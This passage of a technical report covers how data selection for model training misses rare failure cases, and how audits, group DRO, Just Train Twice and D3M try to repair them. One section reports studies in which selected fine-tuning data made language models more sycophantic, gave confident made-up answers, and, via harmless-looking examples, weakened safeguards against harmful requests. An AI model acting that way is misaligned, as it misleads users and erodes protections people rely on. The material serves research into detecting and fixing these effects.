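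Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups on a list, and people also drop small groups from that list. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how researchers had used COMPAS, a dataset about a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The dataset records six racial categories. Of the 59 papers whose handling of race was clear, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and one used the data unchanged. Only that one paper kept Asian or Native American people as separate groups.

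Such choices can change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues prepared a dataset about a bank's telephone marketing in seven ways taken from published papers, then ranked 13 models under each version. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by fairness had an average correlation of 0.04. The fairest model in one version could therefore be among the least fair in another. A developer who uses worst-group accuracy to check a selector could get a similarly unstable result.

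### Honesty and caution in language models

Developers often choose fine-tuning data for a language model by scoring its difficulty or the quality of its answers. These scores aren't meant to measure whether the trained model admits uncertainty or refuses dangerous requests. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) tested whether selecting data by such scores still changes these behaviours. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on selections from about 300,000 questions and answers, which included refusals of harmful requests. Each selection method kept 10% of the text.

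| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Truthfulness | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 42.1 | 24.7% |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 40.2 | 28.5% |
| Highest quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 42.8 | 26.8% |
| Most diverse | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 42.6 | 25.4% |

Models trained on high-loss and high-quality examples scored within a point of each other on the task, but differed by 8 points in how often they refused harmful requests. Choosing high-loss examples, the closest equivalent to hard-case mining, improved the task score. A developer who checked only that score would have missed that the model also became less likely to refuse harmful requests, more likely to refuse harmless ones, less truthful and more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed more often with users' false claims or leading opinions.

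Zeng and colleagues say that the make-up of the selected data predicts the direction of these changes. This fits the sycophancy result, since the high-loss selection contained 31% more examples of agreeing with the user's premise than the pool did. It fits the refusal result less well, because the same selection also had 25% more examples with refusal wording, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests. Counting examples by type may therefore not be enough to predict a selection's effect.

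These results are preliminary. They come from one base model and three training runs per selector, and the results table gives error margins only for the task scores. The paper's measure of total change divides each difference by its usual variation between runs. The high-loss selector scored 0.42 on this measure, which would be less than half a standard deviation and well within noise, unless the researchers applied weights they don't state. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the exact figures.

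Separate evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that rewarding correct answers can make models less cautious. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems that can't be answered because they are ambiguous or leave out information. Standard training could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%, and the models gave confident made-up answers instead. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

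Pass-rate selection would probably make this harder to fix. If the checker accepts only a numerical answer, an unanswerable problem has a pass rate of zero, so the selector drops it along with the tasks that are too hard. The learner then gets no training in recognising that a problem has no answer and responding accordingly. The selector could keep such problems only if the checker rewarded that response.

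Screening selected examples for harmful content may not catch those that weaken a model's safeguards. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that earlier researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attempts to get harmful answers from the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The researchers deliberately looked for damaging examples, so the result shows that data selection can weaken safeguards, but not that it usually does. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models also often lost their safeguards after fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless data.

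### The argument about repeated selection

These experiments used small models and mostly a single round of selection, so the concern about larger systems is an extrapolation. An engineering loop may select data many times, and small losses can add up if each round chooses from what the previous one kept. If examples of a model admitting uncertainty keep 80% of their share in each round, they have about a third of their original share after five rounds. An agent given only capability scores has no reason to restore these examples, and removing them may even raise the score.

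The main objection is that developers usually train a model on honesty and safety after fine-tuning it on tasks, and the recovery with unanswerable problems suggests that a modest amount of the right data can repair much of the damage. Zeng and colleagues measured their models before any such training, so their results don't show how much of the change would survive it. Selection isn't always harmful, either. Choosing high-quality answers made their model slightly more truthful and more likely to refuse harmful requests, though it also refused more harmless ones.

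How well later training can repair the damage depends on whether it includes the kinds of case the selector dropped. If developers use the same scores to choose the original training data, the safety examples and the safety tests, all three could lack those cases.

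## How can developers find and repair what the selector missed?

To find the kinds of case a selector overlooks, developers need cases chosen without it. The simplest way to get them is to draw a random sample. Developers then have people check how the trained model handles each case, or check it with a test the selector never trained on.

### How large a random audit has to be

If a failure occurs in a share f of all cases, the chance that n random draws include it at least once is

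1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, developers need about 3/f draws, where f is the fraction of cases that contain it. A failure present in 0.1% of cases takes about 3,000 draws, and one present in 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single appearance may look like a fluke, so developers may want to see a failure several times. Seeing the 0.1% failure at least five times, with the same probability, takes about 9,200 draws.

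The same formula implies that if reviewers check 3,000 random cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that failures they can recognise occur in less than about 0.1% of cases. If the cases are ten-second driving segments like Waymo's, 3,000 of them amount to just over eight hours of driving.

The set of cases developers sample from also matters. In the earlier example, the selector kept 100,000 of a million cases, including 8,000 of the 10,000 known type A failures but only 50 of the 1,000 unnoticed type B failures. The table shows what 3,000 random draws would contain on average.

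| Cases sampled | Type A failures | Type B failures | Chance of missing type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selector's choices | 240 | 1.5 | 22% |
| The whole pool | 30 | 3.0 | 5% |
| The cases it rejected | 6.7 | 3.2 | 4% |

An audit of the rejected cases finds barely more type B failures than an audit of the whole pool, but they are much easier to notice because they make up about a third of the failures among the rejected cases, compared with 0.6% among the cases the selector chose. Developers can run this check only if they have kept the rejected cases.

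### Recognising a failure when it appears

An audit also needs a way to tell failures from acceptable behaviour. Suppose type B is a planner driving through a faded stop sign on an empty road. An automatic collision test passes every example because the car hits nothing. If human reviewers notice the mistake only half the time, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of catching it doubles to about 6,000. Reviewers should therefore judge the whole behaviour, not just the outcomes the selector learned to predict.

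A stratified test includes a minimum number of cases for each named condition, such as night driving or a particular dialect. If motorcycles at night make up 0.05% of driving, 3,000 random cases will typically include only one or two. A test with 300 such cases has a 95% chance of revealing a mistake that the planner makes in 1% of them. However, a stratified test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to name.

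Very small strata can mislead developers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting biased image classifiers, using validation sets that mostly held only two examples of each minority group. With two examples, accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some methods did better with error-prone automatic group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to unreliable choices between versions of a model.

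Incident reports come from actual use, so they can reveal failures too rare for any practical audit to find. An audit would need about three million random draws to be likely to catch a failure that occurs in one of every million cases. But incident reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or that caused no harm.

A developer can also run several selectors that work in different ways and examine the cases on which they disagree. Two selectors can give very different results. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 40% of Waterbirds, choosing the images farthest from their cluster's centre gave a worst-group accuracy about 24 points lower than choosing by prediction error. On CivilComments, choosing by distance was about 15 points higher.

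Adding selectors of the same kind helps much less. Vysogorets and colleagues cite several studies in which the scores from many pruning methods were highly correlated.

### Reserving part of each batch for random cases

Random cases can also go into training. Suppose random draws supply a share e of each batch and the selector picks the rest. If P(x) is the frequency of case x in the pool and S(x) is how often the selector would sample it, the combined sampling frequency is

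Q(x) = e · P(x) + (1 − e) · S(x)

Q(x) is never less than e · P(x), so no importance weight P(x)/Q(x) can exceed 1/e. With a fifth of each batch drawn at random, the largest possible weight is 5.

The earlier example was a case that occurs once in 10,000 but that the selector samples 100 times less often. If one fifth of the training examples were drawn at random, it would appear about 16 times in 3,000 batches of 256, with a weight of 4.8 instead of 100. The bound limits the noise that weights add to training, but weights still may not be worth using. In Waymo's experiments, full weights cancelled the benefit of sampling hard cases more often.

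The random share also guarantees each kind of case at least e times the exposure it would get from random sampling, though this minimum is low. In the million-case pool, filling all 100,000 training places by mining yields 50 cases of type B, while filling them all at random would yield 100. If a fifth of the places go to random draws, the selector's 80,000 places yield 40 and the random 20,000 yield 20, or about 60 in total. When a selector picks a kind of case less often than chance would, mixing in random draws reduces the shortfall but can't remove it.

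The random cases may be more useful as information about what the selector missed. If developers keep them marked and label them, they will find that type B makes up about 9% of the failures among them, the same share as in the pool. The next selector can then train on a sample that the previous one didn't influence. Once people recognise type B, they can also search the pool for similar cases and add hundreds of them, which helps far more than slightly increasing the random share.

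### Minimising the worst group's loss

If developers know which groups are at risk, they can change what training tries to minimise. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Suppose 95% of cases have a loss of 0.1 and the other 5%, a minority group, have a loss of 2.0. A change to the model lowers the minority's loss to 1.0 but raises the majority's to 0.2. Ordinary training would avoid this change because the average loss rises from 0.195 to 0.24, but group DRO would favour it because the worst group's loss halves. Group DRO gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high recent losses, and trains on all the groups at every step.

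In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that this often fails with large neural networks unless something stops them from memorising the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
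| CelebA (hair colour) | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

After full training, the networks classified nearly every training example correctly, even in the worst group. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so group DRO had no high-loss group left to emphasise. Stopping early preserved the differences in loss between groups. Early stopping didn't help ordinary training in the same way, and on CelebA it lowered that method's worst-group accuracy to 25.0%. In the best CelebA result, average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

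Small groups need extra attention because a model's performance on a few training examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Even with a strong penalty on large parameters to limit memorising, training accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points higher than test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding a margin of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This margin is about eight times as large for a group of 56 as for one of 3,498.

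### Training twice

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which is often expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a first model's mistakes to find neglected examples.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop before it has memorised the data.
2. List every training example that it gets wrong.
3. Train the final model on all the data, repeating each listed example several times.

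On CelebA, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. Across four datasets, it closed three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

The list included 94.7% of the blond men in the CelebA training data, who were the worst group, but most of the listed examples were from other groups. Blond men made up 9.4% of the list, compared with 0.9% of the training data. It hardly mattered which members of a group were listed. On Waterbirds, replacing each listed example with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. This agrees with Vysogorets and colleagues' finding that choosing examples at random within class quotas works well.

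On Waterbirds, recomputing the list of mistakes every 10 passes through the data instead of every 50 lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.6% to 77.1%. A related method that always focuses on the examples with the highest current losses kept switching between groups, and at times emphasised as few as 20% of the worst group's examples. Frequent rescoring can therefore stop emphasising a group before the model has properly learned it.

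Just Train Twice still requires developers to know the groups. Liu and colleagues chose its settings, such as when to stop training the first model, by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The labelled set can be fairly small, however. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

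### What later tests found

Group DRO remains a standard baseline, for example in *ProME* (2026), but later tests have been less favourable to both methods. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. In the hardest setting, none of the methods had group labels, so group DRO and resampling could balance only the classes.

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
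|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% |
| Resampling to balance the classes | 64.3% |
| Group DRO, applied to classes | 64.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 66.2% |

Just Train Twice had almost no advantage on average, because losses on some datasets offset large gains on others. It raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4% on a set of chest X-rays but lowered it from 63.2% to 51.0% on CivilComments. The best method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data.

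Balancing the last layer's training data raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points where a misleading pattern was the main problem and by about 12 where some classes were rare. It didn't help when the test included groups that were missing from training. If a selector removes a kind of case entirely, reweighting the remaining cases is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

Without group labels, developers can still choose between versions of a model by their accuracy on the worst class. On six datasets, this gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. But models with high worst-group accuracy tended to have low precision on their worst class, so more of their positive predictions were false alarms, which can matter a great deal in medical diagnosis.

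The definition of the groups matters too. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that group DRO and resampling improved worst-group accuracy under some groupings but lowered it under others. The makeup of a correctly identified group can also change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most established methods did noticeably worse on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group shifted.

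Delzer and Bender tested group DRO with far less data, usually eight training examples per minority group, and used it to correct models that had already learned a misleading pattern. They compared it with a method in which a generator alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four of their nine test cases. The first two use photographs in which a watermark's strength was a clue to whether the person was smiling. The other two use tissue images in which colour differences between hospitals were a clue to the diagnosis.

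| Test case | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, two minority groups | 7.3% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiles, one minority group | 1.0% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Tissue, two minority groups | 9.2% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Tissue, one minority group | 42.1% | 75.6% | 36.2% |

Generated images had the best average across groups in six of the nine cases. Delzer and Bender point out that this method can work even if the training data contain no examples of a group. But the teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. A developer would need an expert who already knows the right answers for the neglected group. Bender also helped develop the method, so results from other researchers would be useful.

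### Removing the examples that do harm

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, looked for the training examples that make a model worse on its weakest groups. D3M uses gradients to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's score for the correct answer on each validation example. It averages these effects within each group and combines the groups into one score for training example i:

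A_i = Σ exp(L_g) · τ_gi / Σ exp(L_g)

Here L_g is the model's loss on group g, τ_gi is the average effect of example i on that group, and both sums run over the groups. The exponential gives groups with high losses more weight. Suppose two groups have losses of 2.0 and 0.1, so their weights are 0.87 and 0.13. An example with an average effect of −0.3 on the first group and 0.5 on the second gets a score of 0.87 × (−0.3) + 0.13 × 0.5 = −0.20. D3M removes every example with a negative score and retrains the model on the rest.

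| Method | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| D3M without group labels | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

D3M did about as well as group DRO without needing group labels on the training data. It also removed less data than balancing the groups would have. In the age task, the majority groups had 40,000 examples and the minority groups 10,000, so balancing by removal would discard 30,000. D3M discarded about 10,000 and reached a higher worst-group accuracy.

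Results are hard to compare across studies. Just Train Twice scored 63.6% on Waterbirds here but 86.7% in the original paper. Both versions used group labels on validation data, so the gap is probably due to differences in models and tuning.

Many of the examples with the most negative scores seemed to be mislabelled, such as some people with platinum blond hair who were labelled as having grey hair. Some of D3M's gain may therefore come from ordinary data cleaning. The method also takes a lot of computation, since its estimates average over 100 models, each trained on half the data.

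The version without group labels looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on different training examples from the rest. On ImageNet, it separated photographs of tench, a kind of fish, by whether they included a person. This could help reveal a group that nobody had named. On MultiNLI, however, Jain and colleagues had to inspect the candidate patterns and pick the one that matched the known problem. A failure in one of every thousand cases might also not stand out, because it would have few validation examples.

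### What each repair assumes

| Repair | What developers must already have | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random share of each batch | A pool that contains the missing cases | Adds few examples of a rare case |
| Class quotas | A class label for every example | Can't see groups within a class |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Protects only the named groups |
| Just Train Twice | Clean labels and a validation set with group labels | Repeats mislabelled examples too |
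| D3M | A validation set with group labels | Can't add missing cases |
| Generated images | A suitable generator and a reliable teacher | Repeats the teacher's mistakes |

Just Train Twice needs clean labels for the same reason other kinds of hard-case mining do. If a dataset has more mislabelled examples than examples from the neglected group, the examples selected for repetition may include more mislabelled ones than useful ones.

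All the methods except the random share require prior knowledge, which usually comes from seeing the failure. A sensible order is therefore to audit, name the failure, collect or generate more examples of it, and only then adjust each group's weight. Developers also need a fresh test for the final model, because they used the audit sample to choose the repair.

### Records, standards and legal duties

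Developers can run these checks only if they record what the selector did. A useful log includes the source and size of the pool, the selector's version, the threshold, and the share of each known category that the selector kept. It should also include each selected case's sampling probability, because developers can't calculate importance weights without it. Keeping a random 1% of the rejected cases would preserve 9,000 from the million-case pool, including nine or ten of type B.

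*Datasheets for Datasets*, a voluntary documentation template that Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in 2018, includes questions about how a dataset's creators sampled the data and whether they saved the raw version. Developers can answer in a few sentences, which may be too vague for anyone to check the selection.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document how they obtained, selected and filtered their training data, and to give this information to regulators on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement, but they must still publish the summary. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation.

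The Act has stricter data rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Once these rules apply, developers will have to look for biases and gaps in their datasets and document how they selected and cleaned the data. The Act also lets them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. This could make it easier to get the group labels that several of the repairs need. The Act doesn't expressly require developers to keep rejected data, and data-protection law may limit how long they can keep personal information.

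These data rules don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval. Two international standards address some of the same issues. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but the design is inadequate. It aims partly to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios developers don't yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

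Since 2021, the federal road-safety regulator in the United States has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports can reveal a failure that a company's selector missed, but they don't explain why the selector missed it. To find out, the company needs its own record of which similar cases the selector processed and rejected.
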